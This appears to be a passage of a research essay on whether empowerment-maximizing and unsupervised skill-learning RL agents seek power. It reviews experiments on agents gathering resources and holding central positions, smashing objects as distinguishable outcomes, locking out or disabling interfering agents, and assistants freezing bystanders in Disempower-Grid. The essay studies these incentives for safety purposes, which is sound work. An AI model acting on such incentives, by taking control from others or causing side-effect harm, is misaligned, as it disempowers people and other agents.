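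Suppose the agent's skills lead to four recognisable places from the middle of a room but only two from a corner. If the skills are equally likely and the classifier is perfect, the estimates are 2 bits in the middle and 1 bit in the corner, so the seeking policy learns to leave the corner.

The estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment because the skills may not be the best possible ones. A state can get a low score just because the agent has never practised there. The seeking policy will then tend to avoid that state, so the agent will get even less practice in it. SEE therefore rewards the agent for going where it already knows how to do many things, which may not be where it could eventually do the most.

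### To the centre, the ball and the blocks

Ji and colleagues first tested SEE on simulated robots. In the Ant environment, a four-legged robot shares a closed arena with a ball. The classifier receives all 42 numbers that describe the robot and the ball, including joint angles. Under the seeking policy, the robot walked from near a corner to the central region of the arena and stayed there. The different skills then moved it from there in different directions.

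AntSoccer uses the same robot and arena, but the classifier receives only the ball's position, so the agent has no empowerment unless it can move the ball. The seeking policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions. In BuilderBench, a robot gripper starts far from three blocks in the corner of a play area, and the classifier receives only the blocks' positions. The seeking policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and held it there, and the skills knocked the blocks in various directions.

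These results were consistent across five training runs, each started from a different random seed and evaluated in 128 new environments. The comparison methods did worse. With Mohamed and Rezende's method, the robot hardly moved in Ant or AntSoccer. With LatentGCE, a later method that learns a model of how actions affect the world, the robot also stayed still in Ant. When it did reach the ball in AntSoccer, it kicked the ball into a corner, where it should be harder to control. In BuilderBench, agents trained with either method disturbed the blocks but didn't stay near them. Neither method has a complete public implementation, so Ji and colleagues wrote or adapted the code themselves. Their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method also failed to find the most empowered states of a simple pendulum, so the comparison is better evidence that SEE works than that the older methods can't.

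Ant and AntSoccer are weak evidence that changing what the classifier sees changes where the agent goes, because the two destinations are nearly the same. The ball starts at the centre of the arena in AntSoccer and 1.5 metres past the centre in Ant. In AntSoccer, the robot also starts 80% of the way from its usual starting place to the centre. The clearest difference is in the skills, which move the robot in one environment and the ball in the other. BuilderBench is better evidence about destinations, since the gripper left open space and went to a corner. A gripper seeking only freedom of movement would have had little reason to do that.

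All three destinations count as positions of influence here because the agent reached them before using them and stayed until the skill policy took over. If the agent had gone to the ball only to kick it, it would not have waited.

### Materials, tools and shelter in Crafter

In Crafter, an agent explores a landscape it can only partly see. It must eat, drink and sleep, and it can chop wood, mine stone, make tools and fight zombies and skeletons. The game defines 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating an enemy, but Ji and colleagues did not reward the agent for them. The classifier received 12 numbers describing what the agent was carrying.

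SEE's agents gathered materials and made tools. In one episode that Ji and colleagues describe, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword within its 100 steps. From that point, different skills made a pickaxe, mined stone, built a furnace, planted a sapling, slept and defeated an enemy. Building the table used some of the agent's wood but made more tools available. This behaviour fits the resource test, since the agent acquired materials and equipment before a particular skill needed them.

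Across five training runs, SEE's agents unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. Ji and colleagues compare this with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that learned without a task reward. They say both methods trained for one billion steps, but their table of settings lists two billion for SEE. They also did not count the simulated steps used to train the classifier, which the table lists as 0.9 for each of the two billion. The size of SEE's advantage is therefore uncertain.

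The achievement count is also a poor measure of power-seeking. It covers both phases of the episode, so it includes how the agent used its resources as well as how it got them. It also gives sleeping the same weight as making a pickaxe. Variants of SEE show that a high achievement count need not mean high empowerment. The standard version gives the skill policy a simplified reward early in training, which encourages exploration, and gradually switches to the full one. Agents trained with the simplified reward throughout unlocked more than 9 achievements, but their scores were no longer valid estimates of empowerment. With another form of the classifier, the estimates collapsed even though the agents still unlocked many achievements.

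#### Why the agent collects things

Some of the incentive to gather comes from measuring empowerment over the inventory. If an agent can throw away any amount of its wood but can't get more, one unit gives it two possible outcomes (0 or 1 left), or 1 bit of empowerment. Three units give it four outcomes, or 2 bits, and seven give it eight, or 3 bits. The agent would therefore have a reason to stockpile wood in advance even if it could do nothing with wood except throw it away.

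Wood has uses in Crafter, and a tool can make further materials accessible. The agent therefore has two incentives to collect resources, because they make other things possible and because the objective counts the resources themselves. An experiment could separate these incentives by measuring empowerment over something outside the inventory, such as which parts of the map the agent can reach, and checking whether the agent still collects the tools it needs to get there.

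#### Survival

This choice has less effect on the evidence about survival. Ji and colleagues left health out of the measure, so the agent received no direct reward for having more of it. The agent still learned to dodge and kill enemies, as one would expect if survival helps it keep control over its inventory.

Ji and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward of 1 for every step it survived. They report that it learned survival skills but none of the more complex crafting, though they give no figures. If the result is reliable, it shows that crafting was not just a by-product of staying alive. It does not distinguish the seeking policy's reason to survive from an ordinary survival reward. An agent with positive estimated empowerment receives some reward at every step until it dies, so its reward is like a survival bonus that grows with its control.

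#### The shelter

Early in training, one agent surrounded itself with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night. Ji and colleagues call this a house and treat it as an example of an agent changing its environment to increase its future control. But they also list building houses among the behaviors of skills, which run after the seeking policy has finished. Placing a table uses up wood and placing a plant uses up a sapling, so either action changes the inventory and helps the classifier identify the skill, even if the objects protect nothing. Even if the structure kept enemies out, that may not be why the agent learned to build it.

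The examples of tool use, shelter and combat each come from a single training run. An appendix shows objects that agents placed in the other four runs, but each picture comes from a selected episode. It would help to know how often the agents built enclosures, whether they built them more often when enemies were near, and whether the enclosures reduced the damage the agents took.

The agents also planned only a short way ahead. In Crafter, the discount factor was 0.95, and the classifier used states that came, on average, about 20 steps after the start of a skill. The experiment can therefore show an agent preparing for the next few actions, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent would accumulate resources for the distant future.

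### Control over trivial things

An agent that seeks many distinguishable outcomes may find them without acquiring anything useful. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that gets stuck on a switch with many settings because the switch is easy to manipulate and gives predictable results. A dial with 1,024 settings that the agent could set in one move would offer 10 bits of empowerment, compared with about 5.9 for the open floor in the earlier grid example. An empowerment maximizer might therefore stay beside the dial and ignore a large territory.

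Belikov proposes limiting the agent's energy. Every action would use some, and when the supply ran low, the agent's movements would become unreliable or some of its actions would stop working. Its empowerment would fall, so it would have a reason to leave the dial from time to time and recharge. Belikov compares the expected cycle to an animal that forages, plays and returns home. The idea is untested and would work only if the agent looked far enough ahead to anticipate running out. But it suggests that how much an empowerment maximizer seeks resources depends on what is scarce in its environment. If the dial never ran down, the agent could have plenty of empowerment without gathering anything.

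The same problem arose in Ji and colleagues' robot experiments, where tiny differences in position or joint angle could identify a skill. To prevent this, they added random noise to the states while training the classifier, which hid very small movements. They also restricted the classifier's form. Each code is a direction in a space of features that the classifier learns, and the classifier recognises a skill by how far the agent's state has moved in that direction. This restriction favours skills that keep the state moving in one direction over skills that adjust it slightly.

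Without the restriction, the AntSoccer agent reached 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares with the ball during training, compared with 539 for the standard version, and its skills barely moved the ball. In Ant, the unrestricted classifier gave higher estimates of empowerment but worse behaviour. An agent can therefore have high estimated empowerment while staying far from any position an observer would call influential.

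The Ant result also depends on how SEE's classifier was trained. Empowerment is defined relative to the state in which a skill starts, but the version of SEE that walked to the centre of the arena trained its classifier on pairs of states from anywhere within an episode, which only approximates that definition. Ji and colleagues also built a version that follows the definition. In Ant, its classifier learned to exploit small disturbances and its seeking policy hardly moved, though in Crafter it gave the best overall results. The walk to the centre is therefore evidence about empowerment combined with helpful design choices, and different choices might produce an agent that stands still.

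### Why high-scoring states are central

The behaviour of SEE's agents in the arena fits an older observation that states with high empowerment tend to be central. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues explain it with Theorem 4.1, which is the source of the polytope radius described earlier. If P(s₀) is the polytope of state occupancies that an agent can achieve from a start s₀, then

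potential empowerment (s₀) = min over q of max over p in P(s₀) of D(p‖q)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and q can be any probability distribution over states. One way to understand this is as a forecasting game. A forecaster must give a single prediction, q, of where the agent will be when it halts. The agent then picks the policy that makes the prediction as poor as possible. The forecaster's best choice is a compromise at the centre of the achievable occupancies, and the error that remains is the agent's potential empowerment.

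The proof relies on an identity that holds for any repertoire and any prediction q:

average of D(skill‖q) = I(Z; S₊) + D(repertoire's average‖q)

The last term cannot be negative, so the skills are on average at least I(Z; S₊) away from q, and at least one is that far away. Therefore, no prediction can reduce the largest error below the information transmitted by the best repertoire. The forecaster can achieve exactly this value by predicting the best repertoire's average, because no available policy is farther than this from that average, by the reasoning behind Lemma 6.2.

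The centre in this theorem is a probability distribution, not a place in the world. Physical centres often have high empowerment for the additional reason that skills starting there separate sooner. In a corridor of three squares, for example, an agent can move left, move right or stay put, and every move succeeds. It can eventually reach all three squares from any of them, so counting reachable squares would give each one log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. With γ at 0.95, however, the potential empowerment is about 1.39 bits in the middle and 1.30 at either end. A skill that goes from one end to the other has to pass through the middle first, which makes it easier to confuse with the other skills.

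The difference depends on the measure's time horizon. With γ at 0.5, the values fall to about 0.58 bits in the middle and 0.39 at the ends. As γ approaches 1, travel time matters less and the values of all three squares approach 1.58 bits. An agent that looked very far ahead would have almost no reason to prefer the middle of this corridor, but it would still avoid places it could not leave.

#### An open grid, a doorway and a key

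Ji and colleagues tested the idea in small grids where they knew the effect of every action. For each start state, they generated hundreds of random reward functions and used the best policy for each as a candidate skill. They calculated the most information that any mix of these skills could transmit and used that amount as the state's score. They then trained a policy with the scores as its reward. This method estimated potential empowerment much more closely than learned classifiers can.

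In an open five-by-five grid, the agent went to the central square and stayed there. Squares are on average 2.4 steps from the centre and 4 from a corner, counting the agent's own square, so skills that start in the centre can reach separate squares sooner.

The second experiment used an eight-by-eight grid with walls and a narrow opening. With γ at 0.95, the opening scored highest, whether it was at the centre or in a corner of the grid. With γ at 0.5, the opening still scored highly, but so did the centres of the areas on either side of it. An agent with a short horizon benefits little from being able to reach distant squares, so a good position within one area can be almost as valuable as the opening.

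Lemma 4.2 in the same paper describes the value of the doorway in terms of time saved. Suppose an agent repeatedly tries to end up in a particular state, always starting from the same place. It can draw a new skill at random for each attempt or use the same skill every time. Potential empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of the expected number of attempts when the agent commits to one skill, assuming the best possible repertoire. If four equally likely skills each end in a different room, a random choice takes four attempts on average to reach a given room, while the right skill takes one. The reduction is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. At a doorway, going left or right greatly affects how soon the agent reaches states on either side.

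The third experiment, which involved the key described earlier, gives the clearest evidence about resources. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway with the key at the top, so it had to go past the centre to fetch the key and then come back. Being at the centre with the key is a separate state from being there without it, and only the state with the key gives quick access to the whole grid. The agent therefore took a detour to get an object that widened its choices.

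These experiments strongly support the claim that potential empowerment rewards good positions and useful resources, because the reward was calculated almost exactly and the agents had little else to control. The experiments were also very simple. Nothing opposed the agent, getting the key took only a few steps, and every action had a predictable result.

### What ordinary skill learners would do

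The three-square corridor also shows how the predictions differ for a skill learner with resets. If the learner starts at the left end and γ is 0.95, then under the best repertoire it stays there in about 37% of episodes, goes to the middle and stays there in 33%, and goes to the far end in 30%. An agent with potential empowerment as its reward goes to the middle every time. The skill learner has a skill for occupying the middle, which is the best position, but uses it no more often than one would expect if the middle had no special value.

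The difference could be harder to see in Crafter, because agents there have an inventory. A skill learner whose discriminator received only the inventory as input would also learn to collect wood and make tools, because these actions change the inventory in recognisable ways. As with the key to the locked door, this would count as accumulating resources only if the agent collected things its current skill did not need or kept them afterwards.

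The closest thing to a test is the variant of SEE described earlier, which trains the two policies separately. Ji and colleagues note that standard skill learners resemble this variant. The seeking policy acted in a quarter of the episodes and the skills in the rest, so the skills always began from the ordinary start state. The seeking policy failed to find good positions in Ant and BuilderBench, and it unlocked few achievements in Crafter. These results come from three training runs per environment.

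The variant doesn't directly test whether skill learners seek power, because the failure was in a policy that standard learners don't have. But the agent did not reliably find better positions even when separately rewarded for seeking them, so it would be surprising if the same kind of skill training produced that behaviour without that reward.

The two kinds of agent could still differ little in practice. Ji and colleagues present SEE as a recipe that can use any skill-learning method. A designer who already has a skill learner would need to let it practise from many states, use its skills to score those states, and train one more policy on the scores. The resulting agent would have a direct incentive to seek influence and resources, although much of its code and many of its skills might be unchanged.

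## Do they learn destructive skills or take control from others?

An agent can do harm without gathering resources or holding a strong position. It may break things because this makes its skills easier to recognise, or restrain people and other machines because their actions make its results less reliable. Breaking things doesn't require anyone else to be present, and depends only on which outcomes the objective rewards. Restraining others is closer to what people fear from a power-seeker, because the agent does it only if it benefits when they have less control.

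### Harm as one more outcome

Suppose the building with four rooms has a vase in its entrance hall, within reach of every skill, and the discriminator's input includes both the agent's final room and the state of the vase. The agent can then produce eight distinguishable outcomes instead of four, so the best repertoire transmits 3 bits rather than 2. An agent using that repertoire smashes the vase in half of all episodes. With ten vases and enough skills, a perfect learner would break an average of five per episode and leave all ten intact in only one of every 1,024 episodes.

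The objective has no term for harm, so it neither penalises nor favours damage. Being able to switch on a lamp would add one bit, the same as being able to break the vase. If the vase started out broken and could be mended, an agent with the best repertoire would mend it half the time.

A designer could add a penalty of c bits for each smashed vase. With one vase, if p is the share of episodes in which the agent smashes it, the learner's total becomes

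2 + h(p) − cp

which is largest when p = 1/(1 + 2ᶜ). A penalty of 1 bit lowers the share from a half to a third, 3 bits lower it to a ninth, and 10 bits to about one in a thousand. If the learner instead has eight skills with fixed, equal probabilities, it stops smashing the vase altogether once the penalty exceeds 2 bits. Each of the first four skills that smashes the vase adds a quarter of a bit of information and costs c/8.

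If the discriminator receives only the agent's position, the agent gains no reward by smashing a vase or by walking around it, so it may knock the vase over on its way to a room.

### Hazards in the training room

Researchers who want safer skills have measured how agents behave without safeguards. In *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) trained agents in a circular room with four hazardous areas. The agents started each 75-step episode at the centre and observed only their two coordinates. Those trained with unconstrained methods received no penalty for entering a hazard.

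These methods included DIAYN and LSD. LSD belongs to a newer family of skill learners that reward large movements. Like SEE's classifier, it treats each code as a direction in a space of learned features, and it rewards movement in that direction. Small differences in posture earn little reward, so the skills spread out. LSD's skills covered the whole room, including the hazards, while DIAYN's covered less.

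The researchers' own method, HaSD, adds a second term to LSD's reward:

reward = skill-learning reward + α × predicted human approval

To learn what people approve of, the algorithm shows a person two short stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. A network gives each stretch a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the person's choices. The weight α sets how much approval counts relative to diversity. Most experiments replaced the person with a formula that favoured behaviour that travelled far from the start while avoiding the hazards. HaSD's skills went around the hazards and still covered most of the safe part of the room.

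Hussonnois and colleagues then tested the finished skills on a task. A second policy chose a new skill at every step to travel between random safe points, and it was rewarded only for arriving, not for avoiding hazards. It reached 99.5% of its goals with LSD's skills, at an average hazard cost of 12.0, and 98.5% with HaSD's skills, at an average hazard cost of 6.7, which is 44% lower. DIAYN's skills did worst on both measures, reaching 23.9% of goals at an average hazard cost of 23.9. An agent that rarely arrives may spend longer wandering through hazards, so this result doesn't show that DIAYN's skills steer towards them.

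The protection depended on how much feedback the agent received. With only 40 comparisons, HaSD did about as badly as LSD at avoiding hazards. An earlier method by the same group used preferences to choose safe destinations but not routes, and the agent reached some of those destinations in unsafe ways.

Two further environments used simulated robots. In a square room with hazards, two of the robots (a point and a race car) showed the same pattern as before. With a car and two four-legged robots, LSD failed to learn useful skills, so the robots covered little ground and rarely entered the hazards. A better learning method might take them into the hazards more often.

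The other room had a box in the middle, and the simulated person preferred behaviour that pushed it as far as possible. With every robot, HaSD moved the box to more places than LSD did. So in this room, adding the human preference led to more influence over an object than the skill objective alone did.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, had earlier found similar behaviour in METRA, which resembles LSD but measures distance by the number of steps between states. They labelled the left half of an environment hazardous and the right half safe, and METRA tried to cover both. Their own method, DoDont, learned from four videos of an agent moving right and four of an agent moving left. It avoided the hazardous side and covered much of the safe one.

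DoDont trains a network to recognise whether a movement looks more like the good videos or the bad ones, and multiplies METRA's reward by the network's output. If METRA rewarded a step to the left and a step to the right equally, and the network gave 0.1 to the left and 0.9 to the right, the step to the right would earn nine times as much. The agent gets little reward for going to the hazardous side, but isn't punished for it. Multiplying the reward by the network's output worked better than adding the output to it.

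Some of the unwanted skills were ways of moving, rather than places the agent went. METRA's four-legged robot mostly learned to move by rolling, which could damage a real robot. Rolling covered distance effectively, and METRA had no information about wear on the robot's body. DoDont used videos of running as good examples and videos of rolling or flipping as bad ones, and its robot ran upright.

Other safeguards require designers to say in advance what is unsafe. Hussonnois and colleagues describe one from 2022, safety-aware skill discovery, as training a network called a safety critic on user-defined constraints and using it to steer the skills. They object that such an agent cannot adapt to dangers the user did not foresee, so they consult people during training.

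People may not see the dangerous behaviour during training either. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) uses labels instead of comparisons. The labeller, again usually simulated, marks each stretch of behaviour as irrelevant or names its type, such as running or jumping. When the algorithm picked stretches at random, only 15% of those from a four-legged robot and 2% of those from a hopper were relevant. The paper's method of choosing stretches raised the share above 50% for every robot.

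"Irrelevant" here only meant that the behaviour didn't match one of a few chosen tasks, so these figures don't measure how many skills were harmful. They do show how much of their time reviewers can spend on behaviour of no interest. The experiments used up to 1,400 labels. If one stretch of behaviour in a thousand contained something harmful, a reviewer who checked 1,400 random stretches would miss it about a quarter of the time.

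Together, these studies are good evidence that unconstrained skill learners enter hazards they were not trained to avoid, but no evidence that they prefer hazards. The experimenters chose which areas to call hazardous, and in the circular room the agent could not perceive the hazards. Experimenters could test for a preference by comparing visits to a hazard with visits to a harmless area of the same size and distance from the start. An indifferent learner would visit both equally often.

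### Other agents as noise

Other agents make a difference to control because they can undo what an agent does. Suppose an agent can set a switch to on or off, and senses only the switch's final position. If nobody interferes, the agent has 1 bit of control. If another agent flips the switch 10% of the time after it has been set, the control falls to

1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

At 50% it is 0, because the final position no longer depends on what the agent did.

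An agent rewarded for potential empowerment would therefore gain by stopping the interference. With γ at 0.95, 0.53 bits per step adds up to a discounted total of about 10.6 bits, and 1 bit per step adds up to 20. The agent would accept up to 12 steps with no control if it could then use the switch undisturbed. It could lock the other agent out, disable it or pay it to stay away, and the empowerment measure alone does not distinguish between these methods.

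However, the agent only needs the other agent to be predictable, and obedience is just one way to achieve that. If the other agent flipped the switch every time, the first would again have 1 bit, because it could set the switch to the opposite of what it wanted. It would also have 1 bit if it could foresee each flip before acting. Learning another agent's habits can therefore be as useful as restraining it, and doesn't have to take anything from the other agent.

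This incentive also applies to ordinary skill learners, unlike the incentive to hold a good position. A learner with one skill for each setting of the switch would transmit only 0.53 bits with the other agent present, but it could transmit the full bit if each skill began by locking that agent out. The reset would undo the lockout, but only after it had served its purpose. So a skill learner can have a reason to take control from others even if it gains nothing from accumulating control for later.

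In this example, though, the skill could easily avoid interference without restraining others. If the discriminator uses only the end of the episode, the skill could set the switch at the last moment, leaving others no time to change it. If there were a second switch that nobody else used, the skill could set that one instead. The incentive to restrain others is strongest when they can disturb many of the outcomes that the agent could use and the agent has no easier way to avoid the disturbance.

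Belikov describes an agent stuck on a switch with many settings. He expects other agents to disturb it and compete with it for resources, which might force it to do something else. It could keep its control if the others were regular or submissive enough, or if the agents divided the territory so that each had its own toy. He also describes agents that gain control over one another by exchanging messages. If one agent always gives a different, predictable reply to each of 1,024 messages, the sender has 10 bits of control over what it hears, although the conversation achieves nothing. If replying used scarce energy, the other agent might stop, and the sender would lose those 10 bits. Belikov lists domination, competition and cooperation among the possible results when each agent pursues its own empowerment, but he has not tested which would occur.

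### Groups of empowered agents

Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, provide such a test for some simple physical systems. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own sensors and everyone else's actions as interference. For a single sensor reading, their formula reduces to

empowerment = ½ log₂ [1 + own effect / (sensor noise + others' effect)]

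where each effect is a variance. With an own effect of 15 and noise of 1, an undisturbed agent has 2 bits. If the others' effect is 4, it has 1 bit, and if their effect is 14, it has half a bit.

Each agent's best way of using its actions depends on how the others use theirs. The algorithm therefore adjusts the agents in turn until none can gain by changing alone, which is called a Nash equilibrium. It then moves each agent in the direction that most increases that agent's empowerment.

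The first system has two pendulums, each with a motor at its hinge, and an elastic tendon joining their tips. Each agent senses only its own angle. When one pendulum had a much stronger motor, it tended to swing upright and stay there, while the tendon held the weaker one back. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together, but each agent generally had less empowerment than the dominant agent in an unequal pair.

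Two pendulums joined by a tendon provide the clearest experimental case in which one agent gains control as another loses it. It is less clear that the stronger pendulum gained by holding the weaker one back. A pendulum has more control when upright even if it is alone, and the tendon would restrain the weaker pendulum whatever the stronger one's reason for standing up. Each agent also chose its next action as if the other would do nothing at that moment, so neither was planning to subdue the other. Rerunning the experiment with the interference left out of the calculation could show whether the stronger pendulum would still dominate.

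The second system was a simulated flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbours. When the agents followed only this tendency, the flock settled on one heading, and average empowerment fell because each agent had less control over its own direction. When the agents also steered to increase their own empowerment, they formed two streams moving in opposite directions. Average empowerment stayed much higher, and no agent took charge. Agents that pursue their own control can therefore dominate others, cooperate or separate, depending on how strong they are and how they affect one another.

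Shah and colleagues also had some agents maximize another agent's empowerment. When the right-hand pendulum maximized the left one's empowerment, the left one could stand upright even with a motor too weak to manage it alone. In a flock of 100, 99 agents worked to increase the remaining agent's empowerment. They lined up with one another while that agent moved against them. It gained control over its direction, and the rest gave up much of theirs. Agents that seek no control for themselves can therefore still concentrate it in another agent.

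### Helping one person at another's expense

The same thing can happen when a machine helps one of several people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built a set of small grid worlds called Disempower-Grid for *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a revision of their November 2025 paper *When Empowerment Disempowers*. Each world contains an assistant, the user it helps and a bystander. The simulated user and bystander walk to goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and boxes can block their way.

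Yang and colleagues measured a person's effective empowerment as the information that the person's actions transmit to the state three steps later. They trained the assistant to increase the user's effective empowerment without considering the bystander's. After training, they counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's effective empowerment was lower with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

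Effective empowerment can detect losses of control that a list of reachable places would miss. If someone else decides which room you end up in, you may still reach every room, but your effective empowerment is zero because your own actions no longer affect where you are.

The experiment used 400 generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. For comparison, it also included assistants trained to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

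| What the assistant could do | Assistant increases the user's empowerment | Assistant serves the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the first two kinds of assistant, with no statistically significant differences, but very different results for the more capable ones. The ability to freeze the bystander raised the rate to 96% when the assistant served an inferred goal, but not when it served the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander to stop its movements from interfering with the user's goal. The assistant that served empowerment assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated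 the user's empowerment, so it had already allowed for those movements.

Yang and colleagues count any drop, however small, as disempowerment. An assistant whose side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to hurt would disempower the bystander in about half the layouts. Rates of 43% to 61% are therefore weak evidence that an assistant systematically takes control from bystanders, while 96% is strong evidence.

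In one of the worst layouts for the bystander, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the assistant used boxes to make a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third, the assistant failed to help the bystander but did not take control from it. The bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box that blocked the way out where it was. This counted as disempowerment because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out.

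Yang and colleagues also prove that losses of this kind add up under certain conditions. A trade-off here is an action that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. If the assistant makes trade-offs more often than the random assistant does, and the bystander's total loss from them exceeds everything it gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. For example, ten additional trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by 0.2 bits would disempower it unless it gained at least 2 bits from other actions. The theorem mostly totals gains and losses, and doesn't predict how often trade-offs will be available or how often an assistant will choose them.

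The assistant in these experiments acted to increase a human's control rather than its own, so the results are not direct evidence that agents seek power for themselves. They do show that an agent can reduce someone's control without being rewarded for it, because the reward leaves that person out. An objective based only on the agent's own empowerment would leave out everyone else, unless the designer added other people's control to it.

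### A million homes and one bit

An agent's actions can have trivial or catastrophic effects for the same amount of empowerment, which is measured in bits. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a button that cuts the electricity to a million homes. An agent that can press it or leave it alone gets at most 1 bit of empowerment from it, because there are only two options. In the paper's reverse case, someone nearby writes down everything the agent does. The agent then precisely controls what is in the notebook, so its empowerment is as high as it can be, even though little else in the world changes.

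Separate switches for two homes are worth 2 bits, while a single button that controls a million homes together is worth 1 bit. An empowerment maximizer that had to choose would take the two switches. If it could control each of the million homes separately, it would have up to a million bits and a strong reason to keep them. Maximizing empowerment may therefore lead an agent to ignore a dangerous form of power or compete hard for a harmless one.

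The evidence about harm to others has the same gap, because the number of bits of empowerment a person loses does not measure how much the loss matters. In Disempower-Grid, a bystander loses empowerment when a box blocks the way for a few steps. A person who lost the one button that kept the power on would lose a single bit.

One response is to give the agent an objective that protects human power. Salge and Polani proposed that robots should increase people's empowerment, and Cannell also proposed an objective of this kind. Yang and colleagues tested a version that adds the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight, using 110 layouts. An assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly.

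Maximizing the sum of people's empowerment does not guarantee that each person keeps theirs. If an action gave the user 1.5 bits and took 1 bit from the bystander, the sum would still rise by half a bit, so an assistant maximizing it should take the action. A designer could instead set a minimum for each person, but would then have to know what every person affected can do. Yang and colleagues note that their own version already has this difficulty when there are many bystanders.

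An objective measured in bits also doesn't protect people's power over what matters most to them. An assistant that maximized people's empowerment would choose to give them the two household switches rather than the button for the million homes. A measure like POWER can account for stakes, because its designer chooses a distribution of rewards and can make a blackout count for far more than a dark room. But the designer then has to decide what is at stake, and empowerment was meant to make that decision unnecessary.

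Another response is to penalize the agent for its own empowerment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that this can backfire, because an agent that could break a vase might smash it at once to get rid of the option.

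## What unsupervised pretraining passes on to the finished agent

Designers pretrain agents without a task so that the agents can be used for tasks later. By then the resets, the discriminator and the pretraining reward may be gone, so an agent's behaviour during pretraining is only a partial guide to its behaviour in use. Four things can survive: a library of skills that a later controller calls on, a network that further training starts from, the pretraining (intrinsic) reward if the designer leaves it on, and a policy of moving to option-rich states before doing anything else. One agent can inherit several of these, and they carry different risks.

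### A library of skills

The simplest way to use pretrained skills is to freeze them and train a controller to choose among them for a task reward. Pretraining with resets did not reward any skill for leaving the agent well placed, so an incentive to seek power has to come from the controller's task, as the third view predicts. The skills make the agent better at acting on that incentive. For example, a controller that already has a skill for opening locked doors doesn't have to learn to open them.

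The skill library will usually be incomplete. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that maximizing mutual information does not, in general, produce every policy that is optimal for some reward function. This result, Theorem 6.4, follows from the limit on the number of distinct skills described earlier. They conclude that an agent that simply picks its best skill will do poorly on many tasks. Such an agent may also have no skill for gaining power most effectively, or for doing its task without causing damage.

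A controller that can switch skills is much less limited. In the hazard experiments by Hussonnois and colleagues, the controller chose a new skill at every step. Four skills and ten choices give more than a million possible sequences. A controller could use one skill to fetch a key and another to reach a doorway, and hold a position that neither skill would have reached alone. A designer who checks each skill separately can therefore miss what the agent does when it combines them.

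### A starting point for further training

A designer can instead keep training the pretrained network on a task. The agent then starts with the behavior it learned in pretraining, and Theorem 4.1, the main result of Eysenbach and colleagues, concerns how good a starting point that behavior is.

Let ρ be the average state occupancy of the repertoire. When a reward function r arrives, the agent moves to a new occupancy ρ′, at a cost of

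min over ρ′ of [regret of ρ′ + D(ρ′‖ρ)]

Regret is the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward under ρ′. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here penalizes moving away from the starting point. Suppose an adversary picks the reward function that maximizes the sum of regret and this penalty. By the theorem, the best starting point against this adversary is the average occupancy of the repertoire that transmits the most information. The worst-case sum then equals the amount of information transmitted.

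The reasoning is similar to that for the forecasting game described earlier. The agent can always move to the optimal occupancy, which leaves no regret, so its only penalty is the distance moved. Its penalty therefore never exceeds the distance to the farthest achievable occupancy, and the adversary can choose a reward function that makes the penalty that large. The best starting occupancy is the one that minimizes this maximum distance.

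In the earlier dead-end example, the best repertoire ends a quarter of its episodes in the dead end, D, and a quarter in each of three rooms. Moving from this even split to always ending in one place requires a change of ln 4, or about 1.39, whichever place the task favours. If the agent instead started with 1/49 of its episodes ending in D and 16/49 in each room, the change required would fall to about 1.12 for a room but rise to about 3.89 for D. The even split has the lower worst case because the adversary might choose a task that calls for D. A designer who knows that no task will call for D doesn't need this protection, but still gets an agent that initially ends a quarter of its episodes there.

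The proof also shows how a given reward changes the starting habits:

new share of s ∝ old share of s × exp(r(s))

Suppose later training gives D a reward of −2 and each room a reward of 0. From a starting share of 1/4, the adapted share is

(1/4 × e⁻²) / (1/4 × e⁻² + 3/4) ≈ 0.043

or about 4.3%. From a starting share of 1/49, which in the earlier calculation came from a learner without resets and with credit for two later skills, it is about 0.3%. The odds of entering D differed by a factor of 16 before the penalty, and they still do afterwards. For the first agent to become as careful as the second in a single adaptation, its penalty would have to be about 4.8.

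Neither agent is rewarded for having options at this stage. The second agent enters D less often only because of what it learned during pretraining, so its caution would be poor evidence that it is seeking power now.

Under this rule, habits fade if the new reward works against them. If the agent adapts a second time with the same penalty, starting from its new habits, the 4.3% falls to about 0.6%, and a third adaptation brings it below 0.1%. Inherited habits are therefore most dangerous when the task reward doesn't penalize a hazard. If it treats D and the rooms alike, for example, D keeps its share of 1/4 however long training continues.

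The numbers depend on a very idealized form of adaptation. Eysenbach and colleagues describe it as a single exact step in the space of occupancies, using natural gradient descent, a method of improving a policy. A real algorithm changes a network's weights and has to explore to find out how those changes affect which states the agent visits. It may erase a habit sooner than the rule suggests, or never collect the experience it needs to erase it.

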